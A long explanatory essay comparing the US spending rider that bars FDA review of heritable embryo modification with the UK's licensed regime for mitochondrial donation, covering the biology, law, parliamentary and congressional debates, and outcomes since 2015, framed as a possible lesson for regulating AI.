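# The US ban on reviewing heritable embryo modification and the UK licensing of mitochondrial donation: two forms of restraint, and what they suggest for AI

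## Mitochondrial donation and how each country's law treats it

Mitochondrial donation is a form of in vitro fertilisation (IVF) for women who risk passing on a disease of the mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with most of its energy. An embryologist combines the intended parents' nuclear DNA with a donor's egg, so the child has the donor's healthy mitochondria. Journalists often call it three-person IVF, and American regulators call it mitochondrial replacement therapy or technology. In 2015 the United Kingdom made it legal under licence. That December, the US Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, from accepting applications to try it in patients. Both rules still stand at the end of 2026. They cover the same procedure and date from the same year, so people deciding how to restrain other new technologies, including artificial intelligence,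 can compare them.

### The disease and the technique

Nearly all of a person's DNA sits in the cell nucleus, where some 20,000 genes come from the two parents. Mitochondria lie outside the nucleus and carry a small loop of DNA of their own, with 37 genes. Thirteen of these code for proteins in the machinery that turns food and oxygen into usable energy. The other 24 make the RNA parts that a mitochondrion needs to build those proteins. When one of the 37 is faulty, the organs that burn the most energy tend to suffer first: brain, heart, muscle. Leigh syndrome, one of the worst results, destroys parts of the central nervous system and usually kills in early childhood. Doctors can treat some symptoms of these diseases but cannot cure them. (The nucleus codes for most of the proteins in a mitochondrion, so some mitochondrial diseases come from nuclear genes. Mitochondrial donation does nothing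 for those.)

A child gets mitochondrial DNA from the mother alone. An egg holds a hundred thousand copies or more, while the few that a sperm brings do not normally survive. Many women who carry a fault in this DNA have a mixture of healthy and faulty copies. Each egg gets its copies from only a small sample of that mixture as it forms, so one egg may have 10% faulty copies and another 90%. Illness generally appears only when the share of faulty copies passes a threshold, which is often above 60% but varies with the fault and the tissue. A healthy woman who carries a fault can therefore have one healthy child and another who dies of the illness.

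Embryo testing helps some women because the share of faulty mitochondrial DNA copies varies from egg to egg. The clinic makes embryos by ordinary IVF, takes a few cells from each after about five days and measures the share of faulty copies. A woman whose eggs vary a lot has a fair chance of an embryo well under the threshold. Testing helps little if all her eggs have a high share, and it can't help if every copy she has is faulty. Mitochondrial donation is meant for women in these last two groups, who could otherwise use a donor's egg and give up the genetic tie, adopt, or take the risk.

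Ruth is an imaginary patient who represents the group. She is 33 and has mild muscle weakness. Her first child died of Leigh syndrome at age two. She has since had one round of IVF with embryo testing, and in every embryo more than 80% of the copies of mitochondrial DNA were faulty. She wants a child who is genetically hers.

The clinic in Newcastle that pioneered the treatment in Britain uses pronuclear transfer, which moves the nuclear DNA just after fertilisation. It goes like this:

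1. Doctors collect eggs from Ruth and from a donor. An embryologist fertilises both sets, Ruth's with her partner's sperm.
2. Within hours each fertilised egg contains two pronuclei, small separate packets that hold the DNA from the egg and the DNA from the sperm. They have not yet merged.
3. With a very fine pipette the embryologist takes both pronuclei out of the donor's fertilised egg and discards them. What remains is an egg full of healthy mitochondria with no nuclear DNA.
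4. The embryologist draws the two pronuclei out of Ruth's fertilised egg, wrapped in a little membrane and fluid, and fuses them into the emptied donor egg.
5. The rebuilt embryo grows for several days in the laboratory. The clinic then transfers it to Ruth's womb or freezes it for later.

Spindle transfer achieves the same result but takes place before fertilisation. The embryologist removes Ruth's chromosomes, still attached to a structure called the spindle, from her unfertilised egg, puts them into a donor egg whose own chromosomes have been removed, and then adds the sperm.

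In step four, some of Ruth's mitochondria unavoidably stay attached to the pronuclei and are transferred with them. Their DNA is usually a small percentage of the embryo's mitochondrial DNA, far below the level that causes disease, so the technique reduces the risk but may not eliminate it.

Mitochondrial donation is biologically a heritable change if the child is a girl. The donor's mitochondrial DNA will be in every cell of her body, including her eggs, and she will pass it to all her children. A boy will have it too but will not pass it on, which is why a committee of the US Institute of Medicine recommended in 2016 that the first trials transfer only male embryos. It is harder to say whether the change is a genetic *modification*, because the embryologist replaces one complete set of 37 mitochondrial genes with another and does not rewrite any gene. The British health department decided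 in 2014 that the change does pass down the generations, but it reserved the term "genetic modification" for changes to nuclear DNA. The FDA (2017), however, called the result a "genetically modified embryo" in a letter to John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor who had used the technique. Both questions matter in American law because the clause that Congress passed in 2015 applies only where the change to an embryo is both a genetic modification and heritable.

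### Ruth's case in the United States

Suppose Ruth lives in Ohio. Her doctor can offer her ordinary IVF without asking the FDA to approve the embryos, but the FDA claims authority over mitochondrial donation. The claim dates from a letter of 6 July 2001, in which the FDA (2001) told researchers that it has jurisdiction over human cells used in therapy whenever genetic material gets into them by some route other than the joining of egg and sperm nuclei. Its examples of such material included the nuclei of eggs, and ooplasm, the part of the egg that contains the mitochondria. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, trace the authority to the FDA's rules on human cells and tissues intended for implantation. Those rules regulate minimally handled cells lightly and treat heavily manipulated ones as biological products, which puts Ruth's embryo in roughly the same legal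 class as a gene therapy.

No court appears to have tested this claim for eggs or embryos. But in 2014 a federal appeals court accepted the FDA's reasoning for a patient's own stem cells grown in culture, so anyone who challenged the claim would start at a disadvantage.

If the embryo is an unapproved biological product, Ruth's doctor can use it only in a clinical trial, and the trial needs an investigational new drug application (IND). In it, whoever runs the trial (the sponsor) describes the study plan, how the laboratory makes the product, and the evidence from earlier experiments. Federal statute forbids distributing unapproved drugs, and the sponsor uses the IND to ask for an exemption for one set of studies.

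Under the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, an IND goes into effect thirty days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency orders a clinical hold. The FDA may order a hold if, for example, the trial would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk, the investigators lack the training, or the file holds too little information to judge the risks. If it doesn't order one within the thirty days, the trial may begin without its explicit approval. A law's default rule is what it allows when the regulator does nothing, and for new drugs in the US that rule favours the applicant.

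If Congress had done no more than forbid the FDA to spend money on reviewing applications for trials of mitochondrial donation, it would have allowed the trials it meant to prevent. Staff could not have read a doctor's application or ordered a hold, because both take paid staff time. With no hold in place, the trial would have become lawful a month later.

The rider, a clause attached to a spending bill on another subject, has a second sentence to deal with this. The current version is section 734 in the FDA division of the U.S. Congress's *Continuing Appropriations, Agriculture, Legislative Branch, Military Construction and Veterans Affairs, and Extensions Act* (2026). It begins as an ordinary spending limit. The FDA may not spend the act's money on telling a sponsor that an application for an investigational exemption has arrived, or on acknowledging it in any other way, if the research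 involves a human embryo "intentionally created or modified to include a heritable genetic modification". Acknowledging receipt matters because the regulations require the FDA to tell the sponsor in writing when it received the IND, and the thirty days run from that date.

The law treats any such submission as having "not been received by the Secretary" (the Secretary of Health and Human Services, to whom the FDA answers), and "the exemption may not go into effect". The review period never starts, so Ruth's doctor gets no refusal to appeal and no reasons to answer with better data. The ban also affects steps before the application. In April 2016, Zhang asked for the preliminary meeting that usually comes before an IND, and the FDA declined, according to RAPS (2017), the news service of a society for regulatory professionals.

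Section 734 does not mention mitochondria, but the FDA reads it to cover them. In its *Advisory on Legal Restrictions on the Use of Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques*, the FDA concludes that clinical research with the technique "cannot legally proceed in the United States". That reading is natural, but a lawyer could argue that a male embryo carries no *heritable* modification, since males cannot pass on their mitochondria. The FDA makes no exception for male embryos in the advisory, and because no application is on file, there is no decision on this point to challenge in court.

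The older drug law makes it unlawful to treat Ruth, because it forbids giving her an unapproved product without an IND in effect. The rider ensures that no IND can take effect, but it creates no crime and sets no penalty for doctors or scientists. A doctor who treated her anyway would still be taking a serious risk. The FDA can seek an injunction or refer the case for prosecution under the older law, and in the advisory it reserves the right to investigate and enforce.

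The rider is also formally temporary. A condition in a spending act normally expires at the end of the fiscal year unless Congress includes wording that makes it permanent, and section 734 has no such wording. Congress has had to re-enact it every year since December 2015.

The rider does not apply to laboratory research. An IND concerns use in people, so a scientist who performs pronuclear transfer on human embryos or edits them with CRISPR does not need one if no embryo is placed in a womb. A separate, older rider on the health department's budget bars federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos. Such work therefore relies on private or state money, and state laws differ on whether it is allowed.

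### Where the rider stands in December 2026

The fiscal 2026 act became law in November 2025 and carried the rider to 30 September 2026. No new FDA budget was expected by October, so Congress passed a stopgap. Its text, in the Congressional Record (2026), continues funding "under the authority and conditions" of the previous year's acts and lists the FDA's act first. Section 734 is one of those conditions, so the stopgap extended the rider without needing to mention embryos. The House approved the stopgap by 370 votes to 48. The disputes described in Roll Call's *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat* (2026) were about hemp, the Border Patrol and abortion pills, among other things. The President signed the stopgap on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). It runs to 11 December.

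For the rest of fiscal 2027, the House has a full-year bill, *H.R. 8646* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which repeats the rider word for word under the same section number, 734. Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues (2026), who write a blog on FDA law, noted in *Riders on the Storm Part 1* that the House passed the bill on 4 June, and wondered whether the clause might be a step towards tighter limits. That seems unlikely on the wording alone, which is the same as in December 2015.

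Nothing newer has become law. On 7 December, four days before the deadline, Rosenberg (2026) reported in *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* that the Senate was preparing a large package with funding into early 2027, while House leaders were leaning towards a separate funding bill, and the two sides had not agreed. A week earlier, Trapnell (2026) quoted a senator on the Appropriations Committee in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* who expected another stopgap until February or March. Another stopgap would almost certainly keep the rider, because stopgaps usually carry the old conditions forward.

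The rider is a condition on the FDA's funding, so it lapses if the funding does. It is unclear whether a doctor could submit an investigational new drug application (IND) during a shutdown and start the thirty-day review period. Nobody seems to have tried, and Congress can close the gap afterwards. The fiscal 2026 act, which ended a shutdown of about six weeks, backdated the FDA's budget, including the rider, to 1 October 2025.

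### Ruth's case in the United Kingdom

If Ruth lived in Gateshead, across the river from Newcastle, she would be subject to a law that starts with a criminal prohibition. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, as Parliament amended it in 2008, forbids anyone to place in a woman an embryo that is not a "permitted embryo". A permitted embryo must come from an unaltered egg and unaltered sperm, and its own nuclear and mitochondrial DNA must be unaltered. A breach can mean ten years in prison. On this wording alone, pronuclear transfer is plainly illegal, and the law is harsher than the one Ruth would face in Ohio.

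The 2008 amendments also let ministers make a narrow exception. With Parliament's approval, they may issue regulations that treat an egg or embryo as permitted after a specified process designed to prevent the transmission of serious mitochondrial disease. Ministers have used this power once, in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Mitochondrial Donation) Regulations 2015, which took effect that October. The regulations define two processes, pronuclear transfer and spindle transfer, so specifically that a clinic would need new regulations to use a third.

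Even then, Ruth's doctors need permission before they can begin, first for the clinic itself. Britain's fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), licenses every IVF clinic in the country, but an ordinary licence does not cover mitochondrial donation. The clinic has to apply for that separately and satisfy the HFEA about its staff and equipment, including the skill of the embryologists who will do the transfers. A clinic in Newcastle received the first such licence in 2017.

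The second permission belongs to Ruth. The clinic sends her case to the HFEA's Statutory Approvals Committee, with her medical history, her family's, and her test results. Under the 2015 Regulations the committee has to be satisfied of two things about her by name:

- There is a particular risk that her eggs, or embryos made from them, will have abnormalities caused by mitochondrial DNA.
- There is a significant risk that a person with those abnormalities will have or develop serious mitochondrial disease.

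Ruth meets the first condition on her test results. The second depends on what her particular fault does at the levels found in her embryos, and the death of her first child is strong evidence that she meets it. A woman whose fault damages the eyesight of some carriers but leaves most of them well would find it harder to meet, since the committee must judge what counts as "significant" and "serious".

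In practice the committee requires more than the two tests. According to the HFEA, it approves treatment only "where there are no other options for the families involved". Ruth's failed round of embryo testing therefore counts in her favour, since a woman with a reasonable chance of a low-risk embryo would probably have to try embryo testing first. By 1 July 2025 the committee had approved 35 patients, one at a time, and it publishes its decisions. If it turned Ruth down, her clinic would know why and could reapply with better evidence.

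Under the regulations, the donor is not a legal parent. The child may learn some facts about her at sixteen, but not her name. The law lets a child conceived from an ordinary donated egg learn more about the donor.

In Britain, an embryo created by mitochondrial donation cannot lawfully be transferred without the HFEA's approval, so a patient whose application received no reply could not go ahead. The same is true in the United States, but only because Congress reversed the normal rule for drugs, under which a trial may proceed if the regulator does not object in time. Unlike any US official, however, an HFEA committee has the power to review the application and approve it.

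Neither country lets doctors edit the nuclear DNA of an embryo that a woman intends to carry. The US rider covers a CRISPR edit even more clearly than it covers mitochondrial donation. In Britain an edited embryo is not a permitted embryo, and ministers can make exceptions only for mitochondrial disease, so allowing editing would require a new Act of Parliament. The 2015 Regulations on mitochondrial donation exclude any embryo whose DNA has been altered in any other way. Scientists in both countries may still edit embryos in the laboratory. In Britain they need a research licence from the HFEA and must stop by the fourteenth day of development. The US has no federal licence for such work, and a privately funded laboratory answers mainly to its own ethics board and state law.

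## The arguments for refusing review and for licensing

Parliament and Congress made their decisions ten months apart and in very different ways. In 2008 Parliament gave ministers the power to allow mitochondrial donation, then spent seven years on expert reviews and consultations before voting to use that power. Congress put the rider into a government-wide spending act with almost no debate. Critics of each law still object to how legislators made it as well as to what it does.

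### How Congress passed the rider and nearly dropped it

In 2014 the FDA was considering an application from Shoukhrat Mitalipov, a reproductive biologist in Oregon, to run a clinical trial of mitochondrial donation, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Panel Green-Lights Creation of Male 3-Person Embryos*. A panel of FDA advisers met that February to discuss the science, and members of the public raised ethical questions outside the panel's remit. The FDA commissioned a $1.1 million study of those questions from the Institute of Medicine, part of the National Academies.

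Congress acted without waiting for the study. In April 2015 researchers in China announced that they had edited the genomes of human embryos. On 17 June the House received a bill that would stop the FDA from spending money to evaluate such work (Reardon 2015, *US Congress Moves to Block Human-Embryo Editing*). The bill would also have made the agency set up a committee that included religious experts to review the Institute's findings. In December Congress enacted the rider, proposed by Robert Aderholt, a Republican from Alabama.

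The National Academies' *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques*, published on 3 February 2016, concludes that trials would be ethical under strict conditions. Sponsors would first have to establish initial safety and show that the technique was likely to work. They could enrol only women at risk of passing on a disease that kills early or takes away basic functions, and could transfer only male embryos. The FDA could consider female embryos later, once doctors had followed numerous boys through early childhood and animal studies had shown no harm to later generations, but it would also have to consider the wider public debate on heritable modification. The committee wanted "restrictions rather than a blanket prohibition", but Congress had voted for a prohibition less than two months before the report came out.

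The rider got little attention until late 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR. The news strengthened the case for a ban but also led American scientists to examine the existing US ban. Some asked Congress to lift it. Others wanted an exception only for mitochondrial donation, according to Scientific American's *Congress Revives Ban on Altering the DNA of Human Embryos*.

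On 23 May 2019 a House subcommittee approved a draft FDA budget without the rider. Twelve days later the full Appropriations Committee restored the rider by voice vote, on an amendment from Aderholt. The subcommittee's chairman, Sanford Bishop, a Democrat from Georgia, had left it out to start a discussion that nobody had held since 2015, as Wagner explained in *House Appropriators Include Historic Rider to Restrict Gene Editing Review at FDA*. He accepted its return. After hearing from colleagues, he had come to see the rider as a safeguard until the committees that write health law took up the subject, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research*.

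### The case for refusing review

Aderholt argued in 2019 that embryo modification had "too many unknowns, too many unintended consequences". Kay Granger, a Texas Republican, went further, saying it would be irresponsible even to pay for the FDA's review of such risky research. WUGA's *House Committee Votes To Continue Ban On Genetically Modified Babies* also reported a reply from Sean Tipton of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, who said that lifting the ban would not produce any babies. It would let scientists submit a research plan, and the FDA would then do its job of finding out whether the technique was safe and effective.

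Tipton is right about what a review is for, but Granger's position has a better defence than the one she gave. The FDA judges risk to patients, and its advisers could not consider whether anyone should make heritable changes. Someone who thinks the country should settle that question first can trust the FDA's scientists completely and still want Congress to keep them from reviewing applications until then.

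David Prentice, then vice president of the Charlotte Lozier Institute, which opposes abortion, made roughly this case when the rider passed. He described the rider as filling a gap. The 1996 rider on embryo research only withheld federal money, so the FDA could still have approved a privately funded trial. The institute's *CLI Vice Pres. Dr. Prentice on Human Embryo Genetic Manipulation* calls the result a pause, and Prentice stressed that it did not affect gene therapy for people already born. The word "pause" is generous, because Congress has never named a finding or an event that would persuade it to stop renewing the rider.

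Marcy Darnovsky reaches the same conclusion from different politics. She runs the Center for Genetics and Society, which worries about eugenics and the fertility business rather than the moral status of embryos. She mainly argues that parents do not need heritable editing, because they can already avoid passing on genetic disease. She weighs that small benefit against the danger that clinics will go on to sell "enhanced" children, which she thinks is especially likely in the US because its fertility industry is commercial and lightly regulated. Darnovsky (2019) adds in *The Wrong Way to Make Policy About Heritable Genome Modification* that the rider brought the US closer to the many countries whose legislatures had debated and banned such changes.

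The Center for Genetics and Society's *What Rider?* also makes the argument about alternatives in the case of mitochondrial disease, where it is only half true. Ruth, the imaginary patient, could use a donor's egg or adopt, but she could not have a healthy child genetically related to her. The National Academies committee agreed that mitochondrial donation treats no existing patient and so does not meet a medical need in the usual sense, but it still thought the wish for a related child strong enough to justify trials. Darnovsky evidently does not, and experiments cannot settle that disagreement.

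Supporters of the rider therefore include opponents of abortion, critics of the biotechnology industry and some reluctant Democrats. Few of them admire the method. The Center for Genetics and Society called burying riders in budget bills "a terrible way to approach policy making", but wanted to keep this one until the country had something better.

### Objections to the rider

Nita Lowey, the New York Democrat who chaired the full committee in 2019, objected that the rider was a "blanket denial" that ignored the merits of each application. She pointed out that Britain allowed mitochondrial donation under regulation. She still voted for the rider because she thought a budget bill was the wrong place for the debate.

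Lowey's complaint is strongest where the rider applies the same rule to different technologies. Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a Florida Democrat, opposed the rider because she carries a variant of the BRCA2 gene that raises the risk of cancer, and hoped that science might one day remove it from her family. BRCA2 is a nuclear gene, so her hope depends on nuclear genome editing, not mitochondrial donation. An FDA reviewer would have had to distinguish the two from the start, but the Center for Genetics and Society noted that speakers at the hearing sometimes didn't make clear which one they meant.

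Mitalipov objected that the rider does not stop the treatment. He said desperate families were finding their way to countries with "much less rigorous oversight than the U.S." Macintosh (2026), a law professor, makes the same point about a much larger group in *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques for Infertility*. She cites recent studies in which the technique helped women with poor egg quality and repeated IVF failures to have healthy children. She expects infertile Americans to travel for it, and fears that Congress will respond by making it a crime at home or abroad. She argues that some patients would go anyway and might end up in prison, while their children grew up with the stigma of an illegal conception. She wants Congress to lift the rider and let the FDA receive applications.

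Her argument is hard to reconcile with the British model that other critics of the rider admire, because the UK regulations cover only serious mitochondrial disease. An infertile woman without it could not get the treatment in the UK either. The National Academies committee had also named infertility as the most likely way the technique would spread, and wanted federal rules to prevent that. Macintosh thinks the law is failing infertile patients, while someone who shares Darnovsky's worries would see them as the next exception.

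Lewis (2019), another legal scholar, argues in *The American Democratic Deficit in Assisted Reproductive Technology Innovation* that ethical and political views may be shaping the FDA's decisions while the public has no way to take part. She contrasts this with Britain, which held a five-part public consultation on mitochondrial donation.

### How Parliament came to vote

The British process began with a scientific review of safety, which the health secretary requested from the HFEA in February 2011. The HFEA's expert panel reported in 2011, 2013 and 2014. Each time it found nothing to suggest that the techniques were unsafe, which is weaker than finding them safe. The panel also named "critical" experiments that it wanted done before any clinic treated a patient. The HFEA's *Third scientific review of the safety and efficacy of methods* (2014) listed two that remained. One was further work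 on spindle transfer using human eggs that were fertilised rather than artificially activated. The other was to test pronuclear transfer on normally fertilised human eggs and compare the results with ordinary IVF embryos. In 2011 the panel had also asked for tests of pronuclear transfer in monkeys or other primates, but by 2013 it considered them difficult and unnecessary.

In 2012 the HFEA ran the consultation that Lewis admires, which included public workshops, a representative survey, an open questionnaire, open meetings and a patient focus group. The HFEA reported general support for allowing the treatment under careful control. The Department of Health's *Mitochondrial donation consultation* repeats that finding and also notes "a body of opposition".

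The government then consulted on draft regulations from February to May 2014 and received 1,857 responses, according to Hansard (2014), the official record of Parliament. Fiona Bruce, a Conservative MP who led the opposition in the Commons, counted 1,152 of these (62%) as opposed. But the UK government (2014) had asked about the details of the regulations, and four in five respondents said only whether they were for or against the principle. Most of those who addressed the details were favourable, and ministers went ahead.

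People who choose to answer a consultation are a poor sample of the public. Bruce had better evidence in a ComRes poll from the weekend before the vote, in which 41% opposed the proposals and 21% supported them. The HFEA's exercise suggested the opposite, perhaps partly because people in its workshops had time to learn what the treatment involved. The surveys don't show that the British public clearly agreed, so Parliament's votes are a better basis for claiming public consent.

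On 3 February 2015 the Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128. MPs voted without party instructions, after a ninety-minute debate that several of them thought far too short. On 24 February Lord Deben, a former Conservative minister, asked the Lords to withhold approval until a joint committee had reported on safety, legality and definitions. UK Parliament's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Mitochondrial Donation) Regulations 2015* (2015) records that the Lords rejected his amendment by 280 votes to 48. They then approved the regulations. News reports often give 280 to 48 as the vote on the regulations, but it was the vote on Lord Deben's amendment.

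### The case for licensing

The Commons debate, which Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 3rd February 2015* (2015) reproduces in full, contains most of the British argument on both sides. Jane Ellison, the health minister, told MPs that the treatment would be available only to prevent serious mitochondrial disease and would not alter nuclear DNA. Luciana Berger, speaking for Labour, said almost 2,500 British women of child-bearing age were at risk of passing on such a disease. She also endorsed a letter to *The Times* about the burden of proof, in which scientists and ethicists argued that MPs had to decide only whether they had grounds to stop the affected families from using the technique, not whether they would use it themselves.

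David Willetts, a former science minister, argued that the vote would not start any treatment, so MPs who were unsure about the science could vote yes and leave the HFEA to weigh the risks. Of the arguments made, this one best separates licensing from simple permission. Willetts wrongly contrasted the UK with the US, where he thought a vote in Congress would settle the matter. The FDA would still have had to review a trial, but ten months later Congress barred it from doing so.

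Supporters also cited the HFEA's record. Frank Dobson, a former health secretary, said it had operated since the early 1990s without a single scandal, and called it a middle way between a free-for-all and a total ban. In the Lords, the minister, Earl Howe, said it would be "cruel and perverse" to make families wait longer than necessary, according to BioNews' *House of Lords gives green light to mitochondrial donation*.

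### Objections to licensing, and the replies

Many opponents said Parliament was voting too early. The panel's critical experiments were unfinished, and the Bishop of Carlisle backed Deben's amendment for that reason, though he supported mitochondrial donation in principle. In his speech, reproduced in Church in Parliament's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Mitochondrial Donation) Regulations 2015* (2015), he mentioned a family doctor who could not imagine anyone authorising a drug before the tests were complete. Some scientists abroad agreed. Paul Knoepfler, an American stem-cell researcher, warned Parliament in an open letter that it was probably about to make a historic mistake.

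Ellison replied that researchers could finish the experiments before or after the vote, because no clinic could treat anyone without a licence. The HFEA later reconvened the panel, which examined the results. In 2016 the panel recommended "cautious" use in "specific circumstances", according to the HFEA's *UK's independent expert panel recommends cautious adoption of mitochondrial donation in treatment*. The HFEA licensed the Newcastle clinic only after this recommendation. The critics were right that Parliament voted on incomplete evidence, but the licence requirement prevented treatment until the panel had reviewed the results.

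Other supporters relied on history. Parallel Parliament's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Mitochondrial Donation) Regulations 2015 Debate* (2015) records Lord Winston, a fertility specialist, reminding the Lords that doctors also had very little data before the first IVF births. This is a weak argument, since the success of one risky procedure is little evidence that another will succeed. Lord Alton answered by quoting Winston, who had said in 2013 that abnormal children had been born after mitochondrial transfer and that nobody could have predicted it. Alton published the exchange in *Extracts from the debate on the motion moved by Lord Deben*.

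Bruce also objected that the clinic would treat patients without first running a clinical trial, which she called uncontrolled experimentation on children. More laboratory work could not resolve this objection. European law prohibited gene therapy trials that altered a person's germ line, the DNA that passes to descendants. Ministers replied that the law applied to medicines and that mitochondrial donation was not a medicine. Because Britain classes mitochondrial donation as a fertility treatment, a clinic can offer it under licence without a comparison group, whereas American law would allow it only in a trial.

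Steve Baker, a Conservative MP, raised the problem of consent. He argued that uncertainty about the technique could last for generations and that only experiments on people who did not yet exist could resolve it. He said he might have voted differently on a cure for living patients. A supporter can answer that no child consents to being conceived, and that without the treatment this child would never have been born. The National Academies committee, however, reasoned that the parents gain a related child while the child bears the risk, and that consent cannot correct this imbalance, so anyone running a trial must put the child's safety above every other aim. The HFEA's panel wanted clinics to ask parents for permission to follow the children for years, and to ask the children themselves when they were old enough. It also wanted any girl born this way to know that she should consider embryo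 testing if she had children of her own.

The most far-reaching objection was that one exception would lead to another. John Hemming, a Liberal Democrat MP, saw no difference in principle between replacing mitochondrial DNA and replacing a faulty pair of chromosomes, since both changes are inherited and could prevent disease. Ministers could answer that the 2008 power legally covers only mitochondrial disease. The National Academies committee argued that the two do differ in principle, because replacing a whole set of genes is a different kind of change from editing them, and because nuclear DNA carries most of the traits that people associate with family resemblance and offers far more scope for enhancement.

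Parliament has loosened the UK's limits on embryo research and treatment each time it has changed them, although Dobson and Ellison both said that decades of IVF regulation had shown no slippery slope. The 1990 Act allowed embryo research only for purposes such as infertility and congenital disease. In 2001 Parliament extended it to conditions such as Parkinson's and cancer, after the Lords voted 212 to 92 against first sending the question to a select committee, as a peer recalled in the 2015 debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament. Its 2008 and 2015 decisions on mitochondrial donation went further. But Parliament voted for each change in public, and a supporter of licensing can reasonably say that this is how limits ought to change.

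### Where the two sides disagree about facts

Evidence cannot settle all of these arguments. Bruce opposed pronuclear transfer partly because it destroys embryos, and good results from Newcastle would not have changed her mind. Many of the others depend on predictions, which both countries have now had more than a decade to test.

Mitalipov and Macintosh predict that if the US refuses the treatment, its patients will get it somewhere with weaker supervision. Defenders of the rider say it protects children from a dangerous experiment. It does that only if most would-be patients stay at home or clinics abroad turn them away.

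Darnovsky and Hemming expect permission for one disease to be extended to other conditions and then to changes in nuclear DNA. Ellison and Willetts expected the limits in the British law to hold. The test is whether Parliament or the HFEA has widened those limits since 2015, and whether anyone in Britain has used the technique for a purpose the law excludes.

The two sides also disagree about how to find out whether the technique is safe. Baker thought that only use in people could show this, and he saw that as a reason to vote no. Supporters of licensing expected a single supervised clinic to find out at an acceptable risk, by treating a few patients and following their children. A country that refuses review can still learn from one that licenses the technique, and the National Academies committee advised the FDA to use data from abroad. But under the rider, the FDA could not let a trial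 begin even if the foreign results were excellent.

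## What has happened under each policy since 2015

### Whether patients go abroad

The best-known case of mitochondrial donation outside Britain began in New York. A Jordanian couple who had lost two children to Leigh syndrome, one at eight months and one at six years, went to John Zhang, the fertility doctor who later received the FDA's letter. Zhang's team used spindle transfer on five of the mother's eggs. Four developed into embryos ready for transfer, but only one had the normal number of chromosomes. The team froze it and shipped it to an affiliated clinic in Guadalajara, Mexico, where doctors placed it in the mother's womb. She gave birth to a boy on 6 April 2016. *Live birth derived from oocyte spindle transfer to prevent mitochondrial disease* (Zhang et al., 2017) reports that between 2% and 9% of his mitochondrial DNA was faulty, depending on the tissue, and that he was healthy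 at seven months.

Zhang told a reporter that he had gone to Mexico because "there are no rules" there. Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano (2017), in *Mitochondrial replacement techniques and Mexico's rule of law*, replied that Mexico does have rules and that the team had broken federal regulations on fertility research. They had assumed that the egg work took place in Guadalajara, and published a correction once Zhang's own paper placed it in New York. Chan, Palacios-González and Medina Arellano (2017), in *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques, Scientific Tourism, and the Global Politics of Science*, argue that the work harmed Mexico because it gave Mexican scientists no new skills and its publicity helped conservative groups who wanted tighter laws on fertility treatment and embryo research.

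The rider doesn't explain Zhang's decision to work in Mexico, because his first procedure there came before it. Congress passed the rider in December 2015. BuzzFeed dates the procedure to the summer of 2015, which fits the boy's birth in early April 2016. An American doctor could still have applied to the FDA for a trial that summer, so Zhang bypassed the ordinary review that critics of the rider want to restore.

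The rider did affect what Zhang could do next. The FDA cited it when declining his request for a meeting, which he had sent sixteen days after the birth. In that request, he had promised that his company, Darwin Life, would not use the technique in the US again to support treatment abroad until the FDA had authorised a trial. His businesses kept advertising the technique as a cure for mitochondrial disease and as "a successful solution to age-related infertility". In August 2017 the FDA told him that he had exported the embryo without meeting the conditions for exporting an unapproved product, and asked how he would prevent a repeat. Gizmodo described this as an "untitled letter", not a formal warning letter, and quoted the bioethicist Leigh Turner, who thought that Darwin Life could continue only by moving the whole company abroad.

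Zhang's case shows that a determined doctor can split a procedure between two countries. But it is poor evidence that the rider leads American patients to go overseas, since the patients were Jordanian and the rider did not yet exist.

Most of the trade abroad is in fertility treatment. In July 2026 *Nature* published an investigation of clinics that advertise mitochondrial donation to "rejuvenate" older women's eggs. BioNews reports that the clinics were in the Bahamas, the Philippines, Albania and Ukraine and charged more than £5,000 for each embryo transfer. *Nature* found no high-quality studies to justify the treatment. A British fertility counsellor told BioNews that more of her patients were asking about it, and that they assumed it was similar to ICSI, a routine form of IVF in which the embryologist injects a single sperm into the egg.

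A British-style licence in the US would not stop infertile patients from going abroad, because British law also forbids mitochondrial donation for infertility. Spain bans spindle transfer too, so the Spanish company Embryotools ran its infertility trial in Greece, according to BioNews. Scientists from Oregon Health & Science University, where Mitalipov works, took part in that trial. Patients and researchers therefore leave countries with quite different laws because they cannot use the technique for infertility in any of them. Macintosh's proposal would also cover infertility, so it might bring some of them back.

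A licence for serious disease could at most spare women like Ruth a trip abroad, and there is little sign so far that many of them travel. Scientific American's *Eight Healthy Children Born Using Three-Person IVF Technique* (2025) reports that clinics in countries without specific rules have used the technique mostly to treat infertility, and "in at least one case" to prevent disease. Ruth could not simply fly from Ohio to Newcastle for treatment, because the National Health Service (NHS) programme there is for women who live in the UK.

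Companies that want to edit nuclear DNA have also looked abroad. Preventive, a Californian start-up, raised about $30 million in 2025 to study whether embryo editing can be made safe. In November of that year, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. Manhattan Genomics, another American company, announced similar aims in 2025. The rider blocks both companies from running a trial in the United States, and they could not run one in Britain either.

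Nobody appears to record how many Americans the foreign clinics treat, or how many of those patients have mitochondrial disease in the family. Researchers would need both figures to measure how much the rider adds to this traffic.

### Whether the limits have held

Darnovsky and Hemming predicted that permission for one disease would spread to other uses. That has not happened in Britain in the eleven years since the vote. Newcastle was still the only licensed clinic when its results came out in July 2025. Ministers have used their power to make exceptions only once, and it remains illegal to transfer an embryo with edited nuclear DNA. This is decent evidence for Ellison's side, though Parliament also took eleven years after the 1990 Act to first extend the purposes of embryo research.

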